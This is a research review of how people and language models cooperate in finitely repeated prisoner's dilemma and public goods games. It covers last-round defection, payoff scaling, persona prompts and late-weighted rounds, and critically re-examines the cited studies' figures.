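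This measure can easily include round weights. In the ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the minimum belief is about 6 per cent. If the last round counts five times as much, it falls to 4 per cent, the same as in a game of 14 ordinary rounds. By this measure, a more heavily weighted last round should encourage people to start cooperating. But the measure assumes that a grim-trigger player cooperates through the last round, so it leaves out the added temptation to defect when that round pays more.

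Almost everyone in these experiments eventually settled on a plan to cooperate until a certain round, as long as their partner did too, and to defect from then on. With experience, that round moved earlier. In the eight-round game with the small gain from defecting, among pairs who got past the first round, the most common round for a first defection came about one round earlier for every ten games played. In simulations based on these players, cooperation was still declining slowly after 1,000 games.

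*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) describes a longer experiment in which the decline stopped. In it, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first defection in a game came earlier and earlier for about a week, and then its timing settled. After that, 36 of the players got through at least 80 per cent of their games without defecting first, even in the last round, although they earned less than the others.

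These terminal cooperators gave up little in any single game. Against a partner who cooperated throughout, they earned 50 points, when defecting in round 10 would have earned them 52. If the last round had paid five times as much, they would have earned 70 points by cooperating and 80 by defecting. The Wisconsin results suggest that fewer people would cooperate in the last round if it meant giving up those 10 points, but nobody appears to have tested this in a ten-round game.

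A two-round game also can't show whether people in a longer game respond to the stakes of the next round or to all the stakes still to come. If only the last of ten rounds counts fivefold, it is worth five times as much as round 9 but only 36 per cent of the game's total. If people look one round ahead, the extra cooperation should appear mainly in round 9, but if they consider all the remaining rounds, it could start in round 1. Andreoni and Samuelson left open whether starting small has a larger effect in longer games.

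### Greed or fear in the last round

A player may defect in the last round to exploit a partner or because they expect the partner to defect. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2011) separated these motives in an experiment with 180 people at Tilburg University. One player in each pair moved first, and the game had a 60 per cent chance of continuing after each round. In the main version, players made two sets of choices in every round, one in case it was the last and one in case it wasn't. The second mover also chose separately for a first mover who cooperated and one who defected, so they didn't have to guess what the first mover would do. Two control groups played without some or all of these conditional choices and behaved much the same.

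Players cooperated in 48 per cent of their choices for rounds with more to follow, and in 15 per cent of their choices for a last round. Of the second movers' plans, 44 per cent were to always defect. Another 33 per cent came from reputation builders, who returned the first mover's cooperation only if the game would continue. In 6 per cent of plans, the second mover returned cooperation whether or not the game would continue, and in 5 per cent the second mover always cooperated.

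In the games as played, cooperation was 33 percentage points lower in last rounds than in continuing rounds. Reuben and Suetens attribute about 19 points of this difference to first movers who expected a betrayal and about 14 to second movers who had been cooperating strategically. These first movers had good reason to expect betrayal. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel likewise found that people generally predicted the other player's actions accurately.

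The main version had only 30 pairs, and games lasted under three rounds on average, so the exact split between the motives is uncertain. But the distinction matters when a multiplier raises the payoffs at the end of a game, because it increases both the gain from betraying a partner and the loss from being betrayed. When both players move at once, more defection in a higher-paying last round could come from either motive.

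### Groups

In public goods games, people tend to contribute moderate amounts at first and less in later rounds. One explanation, which Kurzban (2001) discusses, is that people want the group to do well but won't contribute much more than the others. On this account, they risk a moderate amount and cut back when the others don't match it. Contributions can therefore fall long before the last round, and a low final contribution isn't necessarily a planned betrayal.

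Reuben and Suetens report that in a two-round public goods game run by Muller and colleagues (2008), strategic behaviour explained more of the final drop than learning did. Confusion may matter too. Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016), cited by Embrey and colleagues, compared play against people with play against computers and concluded that many apparently cooperative contributors had misunderstood how to maximise their income.

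The benefits of starting small may also be weaker in groups. A player in a pair can reward or punish one partner, but a group member who contributes less in response to a free-rider hurts everyone. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) found a large benefit in groups of four, but in a game without free-riding. Each member paid either a set amount or nothing, and the project succeeded only if all four paid. In the twelfth and last round, 61 per cent of groups succeeded when the amount had risen step by step over the first six rounds, compared with 33 per cent when it had stayed low for six rounds and then jumped, and 17 per cent when it had been high from the start.

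Ye and colleagues suggest that one reason their groups cooperated at high stakes, when Andreoni and Samuelson's pairs mostly did not, was the absence of free-riding. They also contrast their result with Offerman and van der Veen (2013), who found that a subsidy for contributing to a public good worked better when it came in abruptly than when it rose gradually. That subsidy made contributing cheaper without changing the benefit to the group, whereas a round weight raises both the cost and the benefit.

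## Do language models defect when they know the game is about to end?

Some models do, but not all. In a comparison of 25 models that Affonso published in April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in the second-to-last round and in none of them in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in the last round as in the one before. All rounds had the same payoffs, so these games show how models react to the ending itself rather than to a larger reward for betrayal.

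### Three patterns in the last round

The models in this comparison played 38 games. Affonso classed ten of them as cooperation games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three others. Most lasted ten rounds, and each prompt gave the total number of rounds and the current round number. The table shows some models' cooperation rates in the first round and the last two. Its final two columns show how often, over the whole game, they cooperated right after their partner cooperated and right after their partner defected.

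| Model | Games | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
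| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 616 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso distinguishes three groups of models: terminal cooperators, which cooperate in more than half of last rounds; "strategic exploiters", whose cooperation falls from above 50 per cent in round 9 to below 10 per cent in round 10; and models that hardly cooperate at all. Not every model fits these groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its cooperation by almost half in the last round, so only three of Anthropic's four frontier models match the paper's summary that they sustain 57 per cent cooperation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not count as exploiters because they cooperated too little in round 9, but both practically stopped cooperating in round 10. Experienced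 people do nearly the same in most ten-round games.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at exactly the same rate in rounds 8 and 9, so there is no sign that it began to defect early in anticipation of the end. Affonso likens its play to that of the reputation builder in Kreps and colleagues' model. In their written reasoning, the Gemini 3 models often mention trust and reputation through round 9 and then switch to words such as "defect". But defection is the better choice in a last round regardless of earlier play, so a model could choose it then without having planned ahead.

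Gemini 3 Pro already never cooperates in the last round, so an end-game multiplier could only change what it does earlier, for instance by making it keep its partner's trust more carefully. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperates some of the time in the last round, so a multiplier could lower its cooperation there. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperates in any round, so a multiplier could hardly lower its cooperation.

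### Who the models were playing

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds, but its defections in the other 43 per cent were probably not all betrayals. Like the other frontier models, it played only against fixed strategies. From Affonso's descriptions, about eight of the thirteen strategies in the prisoner's dilemma games never defect against a player who always cooperates. The others include one that always defects and one that chooses at random. A model that cooperated only with cooperative partners and ignored the ending would therefore cooperate in roughly 60 per cent of last rounds.

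The reciprocity rates also suggest that Claude Opus 4.6's decline from 100 per cent cooperation in round 1 to 57 per cent in round 10 may have nothing to do with the approaching end. The model cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its partner defected. At those rates, it would have cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round 10 if about 59 per cent of its partners had cooperated in round 9. Affonso doesn't split last-round choices by the partner's previous move, but the raw data are public and would show whether the model kept to those rates.

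Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in round 10, and its mix of partners could explain this only if all of them had defected in round 9. That is very unlikely, because Gemini itself cooperated 54 per cent of the time in that round. Leaving out round 10 would also raise its rate of cooperation after a partner's cooperation from 77.5 to about 86 per cent, not far below the Claude models. A partner who had played nine rounds with it would have had little warning that it would defect in the last.

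Affonso calls the Claude models strict reciprocators and the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders, because the Gemini 3 models cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time after a defection. Affonso also likens the grudge-holders' play to grim trigger. The measure can't establish this, because it depends only on the previous round, and a tit-for-tat player would also defect right after a defection. GPT-4.1, at 1.5 per cent, also meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but the table lists it as a strict reciprocator. Llama 3.3 70B fits neither type, since it cooperated more often after a defection (22 per cent) than after cooperation (14 per cent).

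One of Affonso's methods notes gives only 7 to 20 games per model, but this looks like a mistake. The counts for all 25 models add up to the 7,668 games in the endgame analysis, and 56.9 per cent matches 41 games out of 72. That gives a 95 per cent interval of about 45 to 68 per cent, whereas 4 games out of 7 would give 25 to 84 per cent. The paper also reports 54,560 games for the 16 mostly smaller models, more than the 51,906 in the whole study. The 54,560 was probably the planned number, since the counts for those 16 models add up to 47,969.

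The last-round rates are also harder to interpret because they pool different kinds of game. In one of the ten games, players harvest from a shared stock of 100 units and all get nothing if together they take more than 70, so restraint can be the selfish choice even in the last round. Most of the frontier models' cooperation games were probably prisoner's dilemmas, because those had the most fixed strategies to play against, so the pooling is unlikely to explain much of Claude Opus 4.6's 57 per cent.

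### Changes between model generations

A new version of a model may play quite differently from the old one. Averaged over all rounds, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 39 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. Among OpenAI's smaller Nano models, it fell from 15 to 1.5 per cent. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 29 per cent for Gemini 2.5 and 57 per cent for Gemini 3. All these models were in the group that played both one another and fixed strategies, so the comparisons within each family are reasonably fair.

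Affonso's 33-fold figure for OpenAI's decline compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, the defection rate rose from 50 to 94 per cent, a little less than double, so Affonso can't be right to warn that a firm making this upgrade would find its agent defecting 33 times as often.

The larger models show no steady trend from version to version. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 54 per cent of its choices, GPT-5.3 in 23 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 48 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36 per cent. Claude Sonnet's average hardly changed between versions 4.5 and 4.6 (69 and 71 per cent), but its cooperation rate in the last round rose from 32 to 59 per cent, which is the change that matters most when the last round is valuable. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the results give little reason to assume that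 the newer ones behave the same way.

Comparisons between large and small models are less reliable. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in about 40 per cent of their choices, about 30 points less than the larger Claude models, and Affonso suggests that cooperation increases with capability. But Haiku also had less cooperative partners. They had cooperated in only 50 per cent of the rounds it was responding to, compared with 72 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6's partners. If Opus 4.6 had faced Haiku's partners and kept its own reciprocity rates, it would have cooperated about 54 per cent of the time instead of 71.5, which removes more than half of the gap. This correction is rough, because many of the partners were themselves reacting to the model's play.

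### The same nine rounds for everyone

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B play each other and copies of themselves, with one game for each of the 15 pairings. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, all five models cooperated in every round. When told that it would last ten rounds, they all cooperated in the first nine. In the tenth, GPT-5 defected in all of its games, and the other four cooperated in all of theirs. Every model happened to reach the last round with the same history, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the ending.

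Because everyone had cooperated in the first nine rounds, each model received the same prompt in round 10 whoever its partner was. The 15 games therefore only repeat one question a few times for each model, and the settings Pal and colleagues chose make the answers nearly deterministic. The result is clear for that prompt, but slightly different wording might have changed it.

The models had to infer that they were in the last round. The prompt stated near the top that the interaction would last ten rounds and, after the list of past moves, that this was round 10. The models then had to answer with a single letter. Pal and colleagues ran only GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Affonso put the round number and the total side by side and let the models write before choosing. These differences may partly explain why GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro defected at the end of Affonso's games while GPT-4o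 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated at the end of Pal and colleagues' games, although the models were also different.

Pal and colleagues also gave each model a single prisoner's dilemma 50 times and told it that there would be no further interaction. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 8 times, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o therefore defected when the game stood alone but cooperated in a tenth round that had the same payoffs and nothing after it. They may not have registered that round 10 was the last, or they may have cooperated anyway because the partner had cooperated nine times.

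### Smaller models and experience

One way to tell these explanations apart is to announce the last round. An experiment in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* did this in a ten-round, four-player public goods game with Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models. Without an announcement, average contributions rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. People in the human experiment used for comparison reduced theirs by 0.91 tokens a round. In the last round, the instruction-tuned models still contributed 8 to 16 of their 20 tokens on average, while the people contributed about 3.

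Adding the sentence "This is the final round" made little difference. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed its usual amount at all but one of the temperatures tested, even though it was the model that had contributed more in the open-ended version of the game. The paper's explanation is that the model recalls a level of cooperation that suits the type of game rather than working out what its position in the game implies.

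However, the test is flawed because the published example of the prompt sets the game's length at ten rounds but then declares the third round final. A model may have ignored the announcement because of this contradiction. Size alone also cannot explain which models defect at the end, because Llama 3.3 70B and the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 also kept cooperating.

Experiments by Embrey and colleagues showed that people who play many ten-round games learn to defect earlier. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) looked for the same shift in five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three of them (Qwen3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Olmo 3 7B Think) were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, were ordinary instruction-tuned models. Five copies of a model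 formed a society in which every pair played ten rounds, and then the cycle repeated. Each prompt included the results of all previous cycles, but not who had played whom.

The study recorded the round in which each player first defected. Unlike people, the models often switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, or defected early for no clear reason, so the timing of the first defection was a poor measure of whether they were learning to anticipate the end.

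The models' reasoning suggests that some early defection comes from considering only the current round's payoff, rather than from expecting the game to end. In a separate test of 30 rounds against fixed strategies, Qwen3-8B wrote in round 3 that if the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points and defecting earns 4p + 1. It chose to defect because the second number is always larger. This calculation is correct for a single round but ignores the effect on the remaining 27. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move for one round may not produce the highest total, Qwen3-8B cooperated more in the society games and waited longer before first defecting. Llama 3.1 8B changed much less.

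Jung and colleagues also tested whether a few steady cooperators could sustain cooperation in a society, as they had in Mao and colleagues' study of people. They instructed two of the five copies to stay cooperative, forgive occasional defections and not exploit the final rounds. In societies of reasoning models, the other three copies cooperated about 9 percentage points more often and first defected 0.6 rounds later. In societies of instruction-tuned models, the other three cooperated about 10 points less often and first defected 1.4 rounds earlier. The effect varied widely between individual models, with Qwen3-8B's cooperation rising by 14 points and Olmo's barely changing.

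### When the end is likely but not certain

Models that overlook a fixed last round might still respond to the chance that any round will be the last. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested models with the chance of another round set above and below 50%, the threshold for cooperating with a grim-trigger partner. The models knew the chance that a match would end after each round. The tournaments began with two copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and ten fixed strategies. Each tournament had five phases, and between phases, players with higher scores gained copies at the expense of the rest.

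| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o Mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped cooperating at the point where, in theory, grim trigger can no longer support cooperation. When each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last, matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so most moves were opening moves, and the model must have opened nearly every match by defecting. Its partners' behaviour can't explain the change, because a player makes its opening move before seeing what its partner does.

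GPT-4o Mini's rise to 96 per cent is harder to interpret. In such short matches, players rarely have a defection to respond to, so a model that tends to open with cooperation will have a higher average even if it ignores the odds of another round. GPT-4o Mini also died out after two of the five phases, so its average is based on only about 120 moves, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once. The figures do show that GPT-4o Mini didn't become more cautious when another round became unlikely.

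A round that pays much more can undermine cooperation in the same way as a likely ending. If Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini treat a larger payoff now like a smaller chance of payoffs later, Gemini might defect in such a round and GPT-4o Mini might not.

Pal and colleagues set the game's chance of ending at 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B opened with cooperation in all 50 trials at every setting, and GPT-5 did so in at least 49. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro became clearly more reluctant to cooperate as the chance of ending rose. It opened with cooperation in 49 of 50 trials at 1 per cent, but in either 10 or 23 at 50 per cent, depending on which of two conflicting tables is right.

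Pal and colleagues criticise Claude Sonnet 4 for not adapting, but opening with cooperation was defensible over their whole range, because even the highest setting only reaches the threshold. The model's weakness was how it forgave. It defected once after being exploited, then returned to cooperation after a round of mutual defection. A partner who always defected would therefore alternate between earning 5 points and 1 point. That averages 3 points, the same as cooperating, and is worth slightly more when the game could stop after any round.

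GPT-4, an older model, reacted far more strongly to the same kind of information. According to Pal and colleagues, Akata and colleagues found that it defected in every round once the prompt mentioned even a very small chance that the game would end.

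## Do language models respond to the size of the payoffs?

Language models do respond to the size of the payoffs, but not all in the same direction, and researchers have barely tested games whose last rounds pay more. No published experiment appears to raise the payoffs of the late rounds alone in a game between individual models. The closest is the Red-Black game in *You Only Align Once* (2026), which two teams of models play for ten rounds. The game multiplies all payoffs by three in round 5, by five in round 8 and by ten in round 10.

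In each round of that game, each team's members share their opinions and then vote for red or black. Each team gains 3 points if both choose black and loses 3 if both choose red. If the teams choose differently, the one that chose red gains 6 points and the other loses 6, so red is defection. Round 10 carries 40 per cent of the total weight. Against an opponent that plays grim trigger, a team finishes with 75 points if it always chooses black and 105 if it switches to red in round 10. But a team's choice depends on discussion and voting as well as on the payoffs, so the game can't isolate how a single model responds to a heavier round. The evidence on single models comes from games that scale the payoffs of every round equally, reduce what a player gives up by contributing, or delay the return on contributions.

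### Multiplying every payoff

If an experimenter multiplies every payoff in every round by the same positive number, a player who wants the highest total has no reason to play differently. Against any given partner, each complete plan for the game earns the same multiple of what it earned before, so the best plan is still the best. This also holds when the player is unsure about the partner, because expected totals are multiplied by the same number.

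People can still have good reasons to respond to the size of the payoffs. Ten times the money may be worth less than ten times as much to them. Someone who gets a fixed satisfaction from cooperating will also stop cooperating once defection pays enough. That would produce less cooperation at higher stakes, as among the Wisconsin students. A language model can't spend its points, so the first reason doesn't apply, but its training could have given it something like the second.

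Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested five models. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, presented as a story about prisoners, in which each player had to keep its penalties as low as possible. If both cooperated, each got a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each got 6. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They also told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. They repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

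The table gives cooperation rates in per cent at eight of the ten scales. The last column shows the gap in percentage points between a model's highest and lowest rates across all ten scales.

| Model | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 2 | × 5 | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 44.4 | 42.4 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 63.7 | 68.0 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
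| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 71.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 91.0 | 85.5 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 | 63.6 |

Some gap between the highest and lowest rates would appear by chance, so Huynh and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. The shuffles very rarely produced a gap as large as the real one for Claude Haiku 4.5 and never did for the other four models. All five models therefore responded to the scale of the payoffs, which should have made no difference.

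The models responded differently. Grok went from mostly defecting at the smallest scale to mostly cooperating at ordinary ones, and GPT-5.4 Nano shifted the same way, but less. Qwen became slightly less cooperative. Much of the change came at or below a scale of 1, where a person would see little at stake. Above 1, the models shared no trend, and Grok's cooperation rate fell by 22 points between 10 and 100, then recovered at 1,000. This pattern is hard to explain as a reaction to higher stakes.

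The step from 1 to 5 matches the fivefold multiplier in this report's main example. Over that step, GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rises by about 10 points and Gemini's falls by about 8, while the changes in the other three models are within the margin of error. (When the experimenters repeated four of Gemini's ten scales, the results differed by at most 4 points.) The step from 2 to 10 is also a fivefold increase, but GPT-5.4 Nano's rate hardly changes and Gemini's rises by 4 points. The effect of multiplying by five therefore depends on the starting scale.

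An earlier version of the same paper tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large at scales of 0.1, 1 and 10, and concluded that models become more cooperative as the stakes grow. Most of the difference was between 0.1 and the two larger scales, which fits the newer data, but the general conclusion does not. Cooperation varies by 25 points across the scales within a typical model, but by only 15 points when averaged over the five newer models, because the models' changes partly cancel out. In an analysis of the averages for each model, language and scale, the shared effect of scale is also not statistically significant when Grok is left out.

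The newer paper compares the models with a simulated population in which players copy more successful strategies. Larger payoffs give defection a greater advantage in being copied, so defectors take over the simulated population as the scale grows. Among the language models, the share of players whose moves most resembled constant defection instead fell from 44 per cent at the smallest scale to 28 per cent at the largest, with GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok accounting for most of the fall. This contrast does not show that high stakes make the models more inclined to cooperate, because the simulation describes strategies competing to be copied, and the models' strategies were not subject to that competition.

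### Language and persona

Grok's cooperation rose even more in English than on average, from 14 per cent at a scale of 0.01 to 100 per cent at 10. Qwen's rate in French varied by only 8 points over all ten scales. The direction of the change can also differ by language. Between scales of 1 and 5, Gemini's cooperation fell from 74 to 53 per cent in English but rose from 83 to 92 per cent in Arabic. GPT-5.4 Nano's 10-point rise between the same two scales came almost entirely from the other four languages, because in English it already cooperated 86 per cent of the time.

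These differences can't be attributed to language alone. The Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. The experimenters copied this mistake from an existing set of prompts and kept it so that their results would be comparable. Each rate for a single language and scale is also based on only 40 games.

The instruction about character had stranger effects. The next table shows how many percentage points more often players cooperated when the prompt called them cooperative than when it called them selfish. At scales of 0.01 and 0.1, every penalty is 1 or less.

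| Model | Scales of 0.01 and 0.1 | Scales of 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

With very small penalties, every model cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. The averages in the first table combine the two instructions, so these reversals don't show up there. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's overall cooperation rate rises only from 38 to 45 per cent between scales of 0.1 and 1. Over the same range, the rate rises from 26 to 54 per cent among players told to be cooperative and falls from about 50 to 36 per cent among those told to be selfish.

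Huynh and colleagues suggest that Qwen and Grok may have misunderstood the story, since a "cooperative" prisoner could be one who cooperates with the police. Models may also sometimes read the penalties as rewards, which would make the game a different prisoner's dilemma with the roles of the two options swapped. If one player chose B and the other chose A, the first would get 10 points and the second nothing. Two players who chose A would get 6 each, and two who chose B would get 2 each. A selfish player would then pick B, which the experimenters count as cooperation, and a cooperative player might pick A.

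There is some support for this second explanation. In their 2025 paper, the researchers suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku was maximising its penalties when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the scale was 0.1. The mistake is easy to make, since the paper itself labels 10 as the best payoff in the same table of penalties. The Arabic and Chinese prompts come close to telling the model to maximise its penalties. If such misreadings are common, some of the recorded cooperation was attempted betrayal, and part of the scale effect reflects how often a model reversed the goal. The game records are public, so someone could check whether the reversals are concentrated in the two languages with the faulty prompt. The reversals can't all come from those languages, though, because Qwen's difference of 91 points is too large to arise in only two of the five.

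The way payoffs are written seems to matter less than their size. Writing Gemini's payoffs with three decimal places instead of two changed its cooperation rate by about 1 point, whereas raising the payoff scale from 0.1 to 1 in the same format changed it by nearly 10.

### Opening moves and habits

In an end-game multiplier experiment, players reach the round with large payoffs after playing rounds with smaller ones. In the scaled games, payoffs stayed the same from round to round, and much of the scale effect was present from the first move. Grok's cooperation rate varied by 76 points across the ten scales in round 1, compared with 62 points in later rounds. The variation was also larger in round 1 for every other model except Qwen, although round 1 rates are based on fewer decisions and so vary more by chance. Since the partner hasn't done anything yet in round 1, a model must be reacting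 to the numbers in the rules.

Models may then stick with their first choice. Qwen and Grok players made the same choice in all ten rounds in about 60 per cent of cases. For a given previous move by its partner, Grok was 69 percentage points more likely to cooperate if it had cooperated in the previous round. It was only 19 points more likely to cooperate if its partner had. All five models followed their own last move more closely than their partner's, though the difference was small for Claude Haiku 4.5.

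If this is habit, a player that has cooperated for nine rounds might cooperate again in the tenth, even if it would have defected in a game that opened with the tenth round's payoffs. But the comparison combines players told to be selfish with players told to be cooperative. A player that follows its instruction in every round will seem to act from habit even if its earlier moves don't influence it. The instruction could explain much of the pattern for Qwen, whose two groups behaved so differently.

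In the earlier version of the study, the prompts stated the number of rounds, and in most conditions the models defected more in rounds 9 and 10 than in earlier rounds. But at the highest payoff scale, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued to cooperate into the final rounds. Multiplying the payoffs by ten thus didn't make that model defect more at the end, but the increase applied equally to every round, so the last round paid no more than the others.

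### Making cooperation cheaper

Models respond more predictably when the payoffs change relative to one another. *FAIRGAME* (2025), which introduced the software and prompts used in the scaling experiments, compared a conventional prisoner's dilemma with a harsher and a milder version. On average, all the models it tested were more selfish in the harsh version and more cooperative in the mild one, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

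Huynh and colleagues found a similar pattern in the three-player public goods game. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o play it for ten rounds, in English and Vietnamese, and told the models how many rounds there would be. In most rounds, all three models contributed more when the pool multiplier was higher, in both languages.

Raising the multiplier from 1.1 to 2.9 almost removes the gain from free-riding. It also raises each player's gain when everyone contributes, rather than no one, from 1 token to 19. The models may have contributed more because free-riding was less tempting or because cooperation was worth more, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

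Giving the last round more weight multiplies the gain from free-riding and the gain from full contribution by the same factor. More cooperation at a higher pool multiplier is therefore no reason to expect more cooperation in a round with a higher weight. It would be relevant only if the experimenter raised the pool multiplier itself at the end.

Even then, the approaching end might affect cooperation more than the size of the payoffs. Cooperation began at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and collapsed in the final rounds, as the three players in a group increasingly made the same choice. The decline often started early, especially in Vietnamese, so some of it may be a reaction to other players' free-riding rather than anticipation of the end. The instruction about character had a stronger effect than either the payoffs or the approaching end, and models told to be selfish contributed at most about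 2 per cent of the time. The averages rest on only six to ten runs for each model, and all three models are now old.

### Returns that arrive late

When the last round pays more, players have a larger payoff to wait for. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* describes a game with a similar feature, in which contributions to a group project bring no immediate return until the group has put in enough to reach a profitable stage. A player who looks only at the current round therefore has a reason to hold back, and if all the players do so, the project never reaches that stage.

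The experiment compared two small models. Qwen2.5-7B, chosen for its stronger reasoning, tended to free-ride, and its groups stagnated. Llama3-8B, chosen because it follows instructions well, reached the profitable stage. Mixed groups were more likely to escape the deadlock. External incentives could fail during the construction phase. Messages helped most when they contained specific numerical commitments, which the other players could check against what happened, while vague slogans helped only a little.

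The paper attributes Qwen's failure to too much rationality, but it can't show that by comparing one model of each kind, because the two differ in their training data and much else besides reasoning. Free-riding also isn't always the rational choice in such a game. If the group can't reach the profitable stage without a player's contribution, and the later returns are large enough, a selfish player should contribute, and a model that holds back has failed to look ahead. If the others will contribute enough anyway, a selfish player does better by holding back. We would need to know which of these situations Qwen was in to judge whether its choice was rational.

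The construction game also differs from a game with round weights because players lose the late payoff altogether if they don't cooperate early. In a weighted prisoner's dilemma, the valuable last round is played whatever they do, and early cooperation matters only because it affects how the partner will behave in that round. A model could therefore learn to invest in a shared project without learning that a good reputation will be worth more later.

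### What to expect from a fivefold last round

If the scaling results applied directly, a fivefold last round would make GPT-5.4 Nano cooperate about 10 percentage points more in that round and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite about 8 less, with little change in the other three models. There is little reason to trust these figures, because the same models responded differently to a fivefold increase from another starting point. Three of the models are also among the cheapest versions their makers sell, and Grok ran without its reasoning mode.

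The larger problem is that scaling a whole game doesn't change how much each round matters relative to the others, while an end-game multiplier does. Against a partner who may retaliate, the multiplier gives a selfish player more reason to cooperate in round 9 and more to gain from betrayal in round 10. People responded this way when later rounds paid more. A model that calculated perfectly would ignore the scale of a whole game but adjust to larger payoffs at the end. The models in the scaling study did respond to scale, which makes it harder to assume that their response to larger final payoffs would come from correct calculation.

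How the prompt presents the multiplier may matter too. In the Red-Black game, the prompt gives the basic payoffs unchanged and says separately that the current round counts tenfold, so the model has to do the multiplication itself. A prompt that printed the larger payoffs directly would give the model new numbers, as in the scaling study. A comparison game in which every round counts fivefold would show how much of any change in round 10 comes from the larger numbers alone.

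Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, repeated an experiment in which Japanese students cooperated less as the stakes of a one-off prisoner's dilemma rose from 100 to 400 yen. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro three such games, varying the order of the stakes. Whether the stakes were rising or falling, all three models cooperated most in the first game and least in the third. Those models are long obsolete, but the same confusion could arise in any game whose highest-paying round always comes last, because a model that simply cooperates less as the rounds go by would seem to be responding to the money.

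## Do language models keep contributing to a public good, and does reasoning make them stop?

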